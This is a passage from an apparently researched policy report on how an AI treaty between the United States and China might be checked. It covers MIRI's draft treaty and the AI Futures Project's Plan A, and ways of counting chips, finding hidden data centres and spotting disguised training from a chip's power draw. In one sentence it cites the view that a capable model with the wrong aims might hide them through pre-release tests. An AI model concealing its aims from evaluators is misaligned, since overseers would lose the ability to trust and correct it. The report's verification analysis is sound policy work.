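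| Commitment | What it would help prevent | What the other side would have to observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Retaliation for an accident that looks like an attack | Only the warning | The sender chooses what to report |
| Advance declaration of large training runs | Surprise, and a race driven by exaggerated fears | Where large groups of chips are and when they are training | Nobody has to stop anything |
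| Agreed tests before release | Release of models that help people build weapons or attack computer systems | The results, and proof that the released model is the tested one | A developer can use a dangerous model without releasing it |
| Cap on training compute | Much larger training runs | How long declared chips spend training, and whether undeclared ones exist | Better methods get stronger models from the same compute |
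| Limits on AI systems doing AI research | Progress too fast for people to follow or control | What work the models do inside each company | Forbidden research looks much like ordinary programming |
| Full pause | Any new and stronger model | That no chips are training and no secret research continues | Pressure to resume grows with time |

The first three would leave both countries free to build whatever they liked. A declaration could still calm a race that rumours were making worse, and intelligence agencies could check it against their own observations. Tests before release deal mainly with misuse, and which models they cover depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but shared it with chosen organisations, so a rule covering only public releases might never have applied to it. Tests can also give false reassurance. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures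 Project, a non-profit research group, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a very capable model with the wrong aims might conceal them until it no longer needed to.

A cap on training compute is the first commitment on the list that would directly slow development. Limits on AI systems doing AI research are meant to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. To enforce such limits, inspectors would have to distinguish a model improving a training program from one writing software for a customer. Kokotajlo suggests a cruder rule that might require companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research. Inspectors could check this more easily, but it would not limit a company's total compute. If that total doubled every nine months, cutting the research share from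 40 to 20 per cent would set the company's research compute back by only nine months.

A full pause would be easier to check than a cap in one respect. Any training run would be a violation, as any banned missile was under the INF Treaty, so inspectors would not have to measure the run's size. But the longer everyone else kept to the pause, the more a secret project would gain on them.

### The MIRI draft agreement

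The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty that combines a cap, a research ban and a register of chips. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, until someone knows how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

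The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and a five-hundredth of its estimate for Grok 4. It also prohibits developers from adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The lower limit is meant to stop people from greatly improving these models.

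Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began.

Governments would also have to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared and monitored facilities, and submit the register, and would then have to update it at least every 90 days. The 16-chip threshold is based on the training limits. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take an estimated one week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a slightly smaller, unregistered cluster could therefore train a minor model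 in secret, but would need more than two years to train a forbidden one.

The research prohibitions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. They also cover ways of spreading training across scattered chips, and better chip designs and manufacturing methods. These rules would bind human researchers as well as AI systems. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

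Under the draft agreement, a council of the United States and China would govern, and each country would have a veto. If the council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to open it within 24 hours. But the council's decision would have to be unanimous, so a government that was hiding something could block an inspection of itself, although its veto would look very suspicious. The draft also leaves each country free to use its own intelligence services, which may matter more than the council if relations between the two deteriorate.

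Scher and colleagues think an agreement would need more than two countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips to non-members and could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept any of this.

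### Why a compute threshold weakens

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Inspectors can measure compute instead, though it is an imperfect substitute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be trained under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years.

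To keep capability from rising, the two governments would have to lower the cap by the same factor. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unregistered, would take to reach the lowered cap.

| Years after the cap is set | Cap needed to hold capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
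| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After four years, the owner of a legal, unregistered cluster could break the rule in little more than a week. Governments could also shrink the largest cluster allowed to go unregistered, but if they cut it to a third of its size each year, it would be smaller than a single H100 in the third year. They would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which the authors doubt is possible and consider wrong anyway. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is almost two years of average progress. The draft bans research because the authors see no other way to keep the cap effective.

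Longer inference also weakens the threshold. Models can often solve harder problems by working through more steps before answering, and a cap on training does not count those steps. The Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, could complete the largest training run the draft allows in about three and a half hours at half its top speed, then spend the rest of the year running the resulting model.

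Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. Their draft focuses on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. They made that judgement before Mythos, and they warn that more capable models would require more invasive controls. A compute cap would therefore work best if governments adopted it early, but that is when they are least likely to be frightened enough to want one.

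If an AI agreement capped only training, developers could shift their effort to better algorithms and longer inference. The partial test ban had a similar weakness, because the nuclear powers could keep testing underground. A limit on AI systems doing AI research might do more to slow the race, but inspectors would need to see the work itself, which is what companies and armies most want to hide.

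### Plan A

The AI Futures Project instead proposes that research continue where everyone can see it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group released the proposal on 9 July. In *AI 2040*, the group presents its plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction, using a story in which an agreement between Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group assumes that American leaders choose wisely, while China pursues its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so.

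Kokotajlo summarised the plan in four principles. The first is to buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion. The second is "total research transparency", under which companies publish how they train their models but customers' conversations stay private. The third is to spread AI widely so other companies and countries can catch up. The fourth is to make progress reversible, so a failed agreement would return both sides to roughly where they started.

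Under the agreement in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country would first declare its compute and stop all new training, while chips continued to run existing models. After long negotiations, training would resume under the transparency rules. Companies would publish their algorithms but not their models' weights, because a secret project could copy the weights to speed up its own research.

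The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, gives more detail in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones. They move these into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Both then raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. If they cannot, the pause can continue indefinitely.

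The authors chose this over an immediate and lasting halt, which they call Plan S, because they expect treaties to fail eventually. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted about 30 years. If a halt collapsed after a decade, the race could restart in worse conditions, and a secret project would have had ten years to catch up. Even so, the authors say Plan S would be better if the agreement proved stable and more capable AI did little to help with safety.

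Reversibility requires the most unusual arrangement. The world keeps building data centres after the deal, so a later race would start with far more compute. The two countries therefore put their new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move on the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. The authors call this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

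Plan A is less specific about how the two governments would settle disagreements. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes openness as the main means of deciding what to regulate, and says that if one side dislikes a piece of research, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it." *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no decision procedures. Under MIRI's draft, a training run large enough to need permission cannot go ahead if the United States and China disagree about it. If Plan A needs agreement to ban a method, disagreement would instead let the research continue.

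### Breakdown and the American lead

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A would make a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. In the plan's scenario, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the scenario's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

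Plan A relies on the destruction of compute to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that either government would go through with it. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages an attack, whereas Plan A needs the side that was cheated to attack knowing that it will lose its own data centres too. By then the cheating side may have copied its model to another site. To stop its rival from quickly rebuilding, the side that was cheated would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would make up much of the economy by the late 2030s.

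Davidson would start by limiting hardware and let software improve slowly, because governments could add compute later far more easily than they could destroy it. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* partly agrees, saying that a version limiting compute rather than algorithms would be more enforceable.

Other critics think Plan A already leaves algorithmic research too free. In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that open research could produce a method efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the authors replied that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter claimed that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If that is roughly right, Davidson's version would slow algorithms as well as hardware, and MIRI's cap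 would weaken more slowly than past trends suggest. But the commenter gave no evidence for the figure, and a single advance that needed little compute could be enough to defeat either plan.

Under both proposals the United States would lose its lead, which Scher and colleagues openly accept. By Davidson's figures, Plan A would reduce the American advantage in compute from tenfold to less than twofold, and China would also have the published algorithms. Destroying the new data centres would restore the old compute ratio, but China would keep what it had learned. Davidson fears that China could then win a renewed race and that a single dictator could rule the world. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI taking over by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

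The paper argues that Beijing would sign because the agreement would bring it nearly equal with the US, whereas China would otherwise fall further behind. Near-equality is a much larger concession than McGuire, Singer or the Brookings authors would offer. To accept it, Washington would have to fear the technology more than it valued its lead, and Bessent's remarks suggest the opposite.

### Surveillance, power and lost benefits

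Séb Krier, a former British government official, objects that Plan A would give governments the tools for repression, citing devices that monitor data-centre networks and the closure of 90 per cent of training compute. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the US government can already look inside American data centres, and that the devices would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington can see. It also says that the plan would spread power, because more companies and countries would reach the frontier.

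Scher and colleagues make a related argument for their own draft. They write that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. They would limit abuse by defining the authorities' powers narrowly and putting them under the control of several countries.

These replies are more convincing about data centres than about people. To enforce MIRI's research ban, governments would interview AI researchers and track where they worked, and an authoritarian government could easily use that information for other purposes. Plan A avoids some of this by allowing more research, but it relies on regulators in both countries showing the public what they do. Krier asks whether Plan A is based on knowledge of how the Chinese state works. Plan A's response to that passage explains why China would want the agreement but doesn't answer the question.

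Krier also dislikes how much the plan tries to settle in advance, and thinks societies do better by trial and error. The authors reply that Plan A would give companies ten years to learn from their mistakes, rather than the few months they would have if they were racing each other.

Limits on AI could also delay cures for diseases and other benefits. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models and would exempt safe applications such as self-driving cars. Kokotajlo thinks that even today's models, without further improvement, would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. Plan A promises much more, with an economy that roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Krier doubts that growth will reach even 50 per cent in 2032. If he is right, a slowdown would leave people with much less than Plan A promises. People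 would lose the most from a slowdown if AI could cure many diseases well before it became dangerous, and nobody yet knows whether it could.

### Regulating at home first

The authors think Plan A or something like it has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it does happen, there is about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, but that every alternative is worse.

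By the end of July, less than three weeks after the plan's release, Kokotajlo had come to prefer that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. IFP's estimate that distillation recovers about half of the American lead partly supports this argument. If the United States stopped completely with an eight-month lead, and Chinese companies with nothing new to copy advanced at half their previous speed, they would need 16 months to catch up rather than eight.

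Washington could begin this way without foreign inspectors, because it can order American companies to show it what they are doing. But Beijing would have to believe those companies were obeying the rules before it adopted matching ones, and Washington would then want the same assurance about Chinese companies.

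## Finding undeclared chips and undeclared research

A country that wanted to break an AI agreement in secret would probably use chips, buildings and researchers that it had never declared. The other side could find out either by counting all the chips made and noticing that some were missing, or by discovering the secret project. Both approaches could work fairly well against a project as large as today's frontier training runs, but not reliably against a few dozen people with a small cluster, who could still do important research.

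*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies three tasks in enforcing any limit on AI hardware. Governments must ensure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden, bring all new chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that are unmonitored. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail first. As methods improve, violations need less compute, so smaller sites become dangerous, and small sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

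### Counting chips from factory to data centre

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that governments focus on tracking chips rather than looking for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres. Most probably hold no AI chips, and a developer could split a single training run across several that do. The most advanced chips, however, come from fewer than 20 factories.

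The count would start at those factories, with the finished chips and the parts that go into them. Inspectors could use the parts to check how many chips a manufacturer reports. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a packaging plant has received eight million stacks, enough for at most a million chips. If the plant reports only 900,000 chips, it would have to show inspectors the other 800,000 stacks or explain what happened to them.

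Inspectors would then follow the chips to their buyers. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Finding where the chips are is harder than finding who owns them, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips.

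Under an agreement, owners would register each chip's serial number and location and report every sale. To check the register, inspectors could visit a data centre and look for a random sample of the chips listed there. If 5 per cent were missing, a sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Cameras and seals would make it harder to move chips between visits.

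Comparing a company's chip imports with the chips at its sites can reveal a shortfall. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

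Inspectors could also check where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A dishonest owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

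The chip's key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could have another device answer in the chip's place. In late 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that chips secure enough to resist a government were at least two years away. In April 2026, Ansari still rated the strongly tamper-resistant version as needing research. Some existing chips could report their location after a software update, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install it.

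### What an unexplained remainder would prove

Even if every government were honest, the count would not balance. The table gives an invented example, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | Estimate | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made so far | 20.0 | ± 1.0 |
| Broken or scrapped | 0.4 | ± 0.2 |
| In transit or storage | 0.6 | ± 0.1 |
| Registered and confirmed by inspectors | 18.5 | ± 0.1 |
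| Unexplained remainder | 0.5 | ± 1.0 |

If the errors are independent, they combine to about one million chips, nearly all of it from past production. The remainder of half a million is therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to 1.5 million hidden chips.

Public estimates of past chip production could realistically be off by 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a bookkeeping mistake over Oracle's chips that had inflated Epoch's world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Another source of error, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is that Nvidia doesn't consistently report how many chips of each type it sells, so Epoch has to infer the numbers from revenue and prices. Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from computing products in the year to January 2025. That would be 3.4 million chips at an illustrative average price of $30,000, or 3.8 million at $27,000.

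Governments could make a much better estimate by demanding the companies' own records. If the records reduced the production error to 1 per cent, the remainder in the example would be 0.5 million, give or take 0.3 million. Inspectors could then be fairly sure that some chips were missing, though they still wouldn't know who had them.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the number of chips actually unaccounted for is on the order of a million, and treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is too loose to be reassuring, because a million H100s running at half their top speed could do in six days all the computation that Epoch estimates went into the Grok 4 training run. The missing chips probably belong to many small, unrelated owners, but the count alone cannot show that.

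Beijing would find it harder than Washington to detect undeclared chips. If the United States has 72 per cent of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, a 1 per cent error in its declaration would be 144,000 H100-equivalents. The same error in the declaration of a country with 10 per cent of the stock would be 20,000. Beijing would also have to trust records from Nvidia, TSMC and the Korean memory makers, which are American or based in countries allied with or friendly to Washington.

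### Smuggled chips and Chinese production

American export controls have created a large stock of chips in China whose owners have good reason not to declare them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch reached that figure in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half were in a single American case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. Epoch then guessed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, so each chip in a known case could represent between 1.25 and ten smuggled chips. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume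 each was likely to sell.

Other estimates are lower, though the ranges overlap widely. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called the data patchy and likely unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

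Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The same month, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade and company data to identify three likely routes for restricted chips, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes. The US government may know more than it has published. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the government keeps a credible secret estimate, but argues that the government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information about who the customers are.

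A complete Chinese declaration would have to include the smuggled chips. Selling them is not illegal in China, but their owners might fear losing them or exposing their suppliers. Unless the agreement included an amnesty, Beijing could declare every chip it knew about and still be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips. Washington would struggle to tell an honest undercount from cheating, since declarations of 300,000 and 1.5 million smuggled chips would both fall within Epoch's range.

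Domestic production also makes chips harder to count. Nvidia's chips leave records at foreign factories and customs offices before they reach China, but Huawei's can go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre without crossing a border. If Huawei makes the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch expects in 2026, a 10 per cent undercount would miss 88,000 of them. Inspectors would need access to the plants that make the logic dies, the memory and the finished packages. They would also need to count the foreign parts that Huawei has stockpiled, which would not appear in any Chinese factory's output.

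Koopmanschap and Barten propose that governments halt production at any factory inspectors cannot track. They think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. That makes new production easier to control than existing chips, provided Beijing admits the inspectors. If it refused them, it would be unlikely to close its own factories while Nvidia's suppliers kept working.

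### Searching for hidden data centres

Inspectors who found a shortfall in the count would know that chips might be missing, but not where to look. Researchers outside government already search for large data centres. Epoch AI starts with permits and company announcements and confirms the details with satellite images, though it told 404 Media, for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. Researchers can also use satellite images to check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that the construction visible in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis did not match the announced timelines.

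Cooling equipment is the most visible part of a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, with a row of cooling towers beside it. That would look odd, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

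The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on visibility and how long each site, running at half its top speed, would take to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty or to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

| H100s at the site | Power | How visible it is without concealment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Very | 3 hours | 2 months |
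| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | Usually visible to satellites | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Hard to tell from other businesses | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | No distinctive exterior | 4 months | 160 years |

Satellites could therefore do much to enforce a cap near today's frontier, since a site small enough to pass for a supermarket would need 16 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. They would be far less useful for enforcing MIRI's cap, which the same site could exceed in 12 days. A lower cap may be safer if both sides keep to it, but it is much harder to verify. A high cap would also become harder to verify as governments lowered it to keep up with better training methods.

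The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from one openly published program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but chips are becoming more efficient. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, their performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, the computing power of 100,000 H100s, which now requires 130 megawatts, would require less than 10 megawatts in about five and a half years.

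Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night while most businesses use less at night. But some factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw near-constant power at 10 megawatts. A 100-kilowatt site would be one among millions of commercial customers, and a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million customers would produce 10,000 false leads. Ansari notes that nobody has published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. A foreign government would also need the utility's records, and a state could generate its own power off the grid. Infrared images can show waste heat without the cooperation of the state or the utility, though other industries give off heat too.

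All these estimates become less reliable if the owner tries to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out concealed sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. A hidden site is probably easiest to find before it opens. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concluded that a state could build an underwater data centre, but only under demanding conditions. Other governments would be more likely to notice the construction and the orders to specialised suppliers than to find the finished site.

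Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how long a search would take. Inspectors may have only a few months to find a site while it is being built, since xAI took about four months in 2024 to install the first 100,000 chips at its Colossus site in Memphis. A secret project would probably take longer because it would have to disguise its deliveries. For comparison, the North Korean case took the IAEA almost eleven months, although the agency knew which buildings it wanted to see.

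A project could also divide its chips among many small sites and connect them. Companies have already trained fairly small models this way over ordinary internet connections, but Ansari says it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that such a project would be highly unlikely to stay secret. Each extra site requires more purchases and more people, so MIRI may be right about a large project, but the argument is weaker for one with only a few sites.

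### People who might talk

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them might report it. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 500 people would have a 99 per cent chance of exposure within a year, while one with 20 people would have an 18 per cent chance. But a government would choose people it trusted and threaten the rest. If that reduced each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 per cent, the larger project's chance of exposure would fall to 39 per cent.

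*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of six possible layers of verification. All three have precedents and need little new technology. Their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are, and how well they can lie. China and the United States would both probably prosecute a citizen who told foreigners about a secret state programme, so an agreement would have to protect such reports explicitly.

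Intelligence agencies can also wrongly conclude that a programme exists, as US and British agencies did about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. An informant's report would usually be a reason to ask for an inspection rather than proof of a violation.

### Research that needs few chips

The hardest commitment to check would be a ban on research, such as the one in MIRI's draft. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) looks for ways to verify such a ban. Scher, who also led the work on the draft, cites a study of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of those methods. Under MIRI's draft, clusters of up to 16 H100s need no registration, so a secret group could do such work without owning any illegal chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all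 clusters of that size.

Inspectors still have two advantages. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are useful. The necessary skills are also rare. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have them, few enough for governments to know who most of them are.

He lists 28 possible measures, and would rely most on intelligence and whistleblowers to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays fraud whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, with asylum for informants and their families.

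Inspectors could also interview leading researchers about their work since the ban, and search offices and computers under an international warrant. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff, and it lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, but it would also discourage researchers from accusing their own government.

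Known AI companies would be easier to watch. They could declare their research plans in advance, keep records for inspectors, and accept full-time auditors like those the US nuclear regulator has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Software on work computers could flag forbidden projects, and an AI system could review the company's code without showing it to the inspectors. Under the strictest controls, researchers would work in secure rooms without personal devices. Inspectors might also test new models for improvements that the permitted research could not explain, although current tests are too unreliable to prove a violation.

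Scher thinks it would be straightforward to introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees, though he expects the statements to be useless against a competent cheat. Lie detectors are not reliable enough to settle a case, but he thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Automated code review is more promising, but inspectors would have to be sure that it covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Even then, it would cover only the companies they knew about.

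The ban might reduce research more by deterring it than by detecting it. Most companies would obey, investors would leave, and many scientists would not risk prison. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, efficiency improvements that now take a year would take 10 to 100 years. The cap on training compute would then stay effective for much longer than past trends suggest.

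AI systems that can do research themselves would make searching for people much less useful, because a secret project could use copies of a model instead of scientists, who might talk or attract attention by leaving their jobs. The project would still need chips, so searching for hidden compute would become more important. Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the greatest difficulty, even for a ban on research. He remains unsure how easy such a ban would be to verify.

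Scher rates whistleblowing and intelligence as the most useful measures against secret projects. They would carry less risk of repression than constant monitoring because they do not require a permanent record of what every scientist is doing.

### Which methods are ready

Ansari rates 20 hardware measures by technical readiness. "Available now" means a working system or prototype exists, and "near term" means engineers could build one without fundamental research. The table combines these ratings with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on satellites and Scher's findings on people and research.

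| Method | Readiness | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Available now | Chips missing from declared sites | Inspectors must know where to go |
| Trade records | Available now | Chips diverted across borders | Say little about domestic production |
| Chip registry | Near term | Who should have each chip | Misses old chips that owners hide |
| Remote location checks | Near term in software, research needed for strong security | Chips that have moved | A government could defeat current security |
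| Satellite images | Available now | Sites above about 10 MW | Small or concealed sites |
| Power monitoring | Available now for large sites | Unusual constant demand | Other industries look similar |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now | Secret projects of any size | Fear and loyalty |
| Automated code review | Existing tools need adapting | Forbidden research at known companies | Misses secret groups |

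Ansari concludes that the measures a treaty most needs are the least mature and will take six to eight years or more. Most of that time is needed for new chips that can measure or restrict their own use, which would help mainly at declared sites. Checking that declarations are complete is less of a problem, since inspectors, registries and informants do not require a new generation of chips. MIRI's *Summary* similarly says that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost immediately.

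However, a method's readiness is a poor guide to how much confidence it would give. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether enforcement is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's work. Even if both governments could build a chip registry in a year, they would still argue about the chips made before it existed. Either government could reduce that problem now by requiring its own companies to preserve their production and sales records, without waiting for the other to agree.

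## Checking what declared data centres are used for

Inspectors who have counted every chip in a data centre still don't know what the chips are doing. To find out, inspectors have to monitor the work as it happens or make the operator keep records that can be tested later. By late 2026 researchers could recognise training from the electric current drawn by a single chip and reproduce a model's calculations to the last digit. But nobody had shown that a complete verification system would work in a large data centre if the host government wanted to cheat.

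Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives three examples of what a government might need to prove: that certain chips only run finished models, that the model in use passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the field, but these examples match the commitments that negotiators are most likely to discuss.

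### These chips only run finished models

Training repeatedly updates a model's weights, while inference leaves them unchanged. This difference shows in the chip's electric current, which inspectors can measure with a sensor around the supply cable, without relying on the chip's own reports.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second samples from an Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models that were new to it. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A detector hardened against such disguises still caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of the four cases.

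A detector trained on known ways of cheating may miss new ones. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU doing only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. This method caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows containing prohibited training, including training hidden in five different ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

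If 100,000 chips each raised a false alarm that often, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They could probably ignore alarms from isolated chips, because a large training run uses thousands at once. But Kimpson tested only one chip, and the model on it had 168 million weights, while the largest models have a trillion or more.

The recordings of permitted work are the weak point. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, and the detector then completely missed one kind of hidden training. It still caught more than 99 per cent of ordinary training, so inspectors who tested it only with that would have thought it was working. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chip did while they made the recordings. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to evade the detector, as a government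 surely would.

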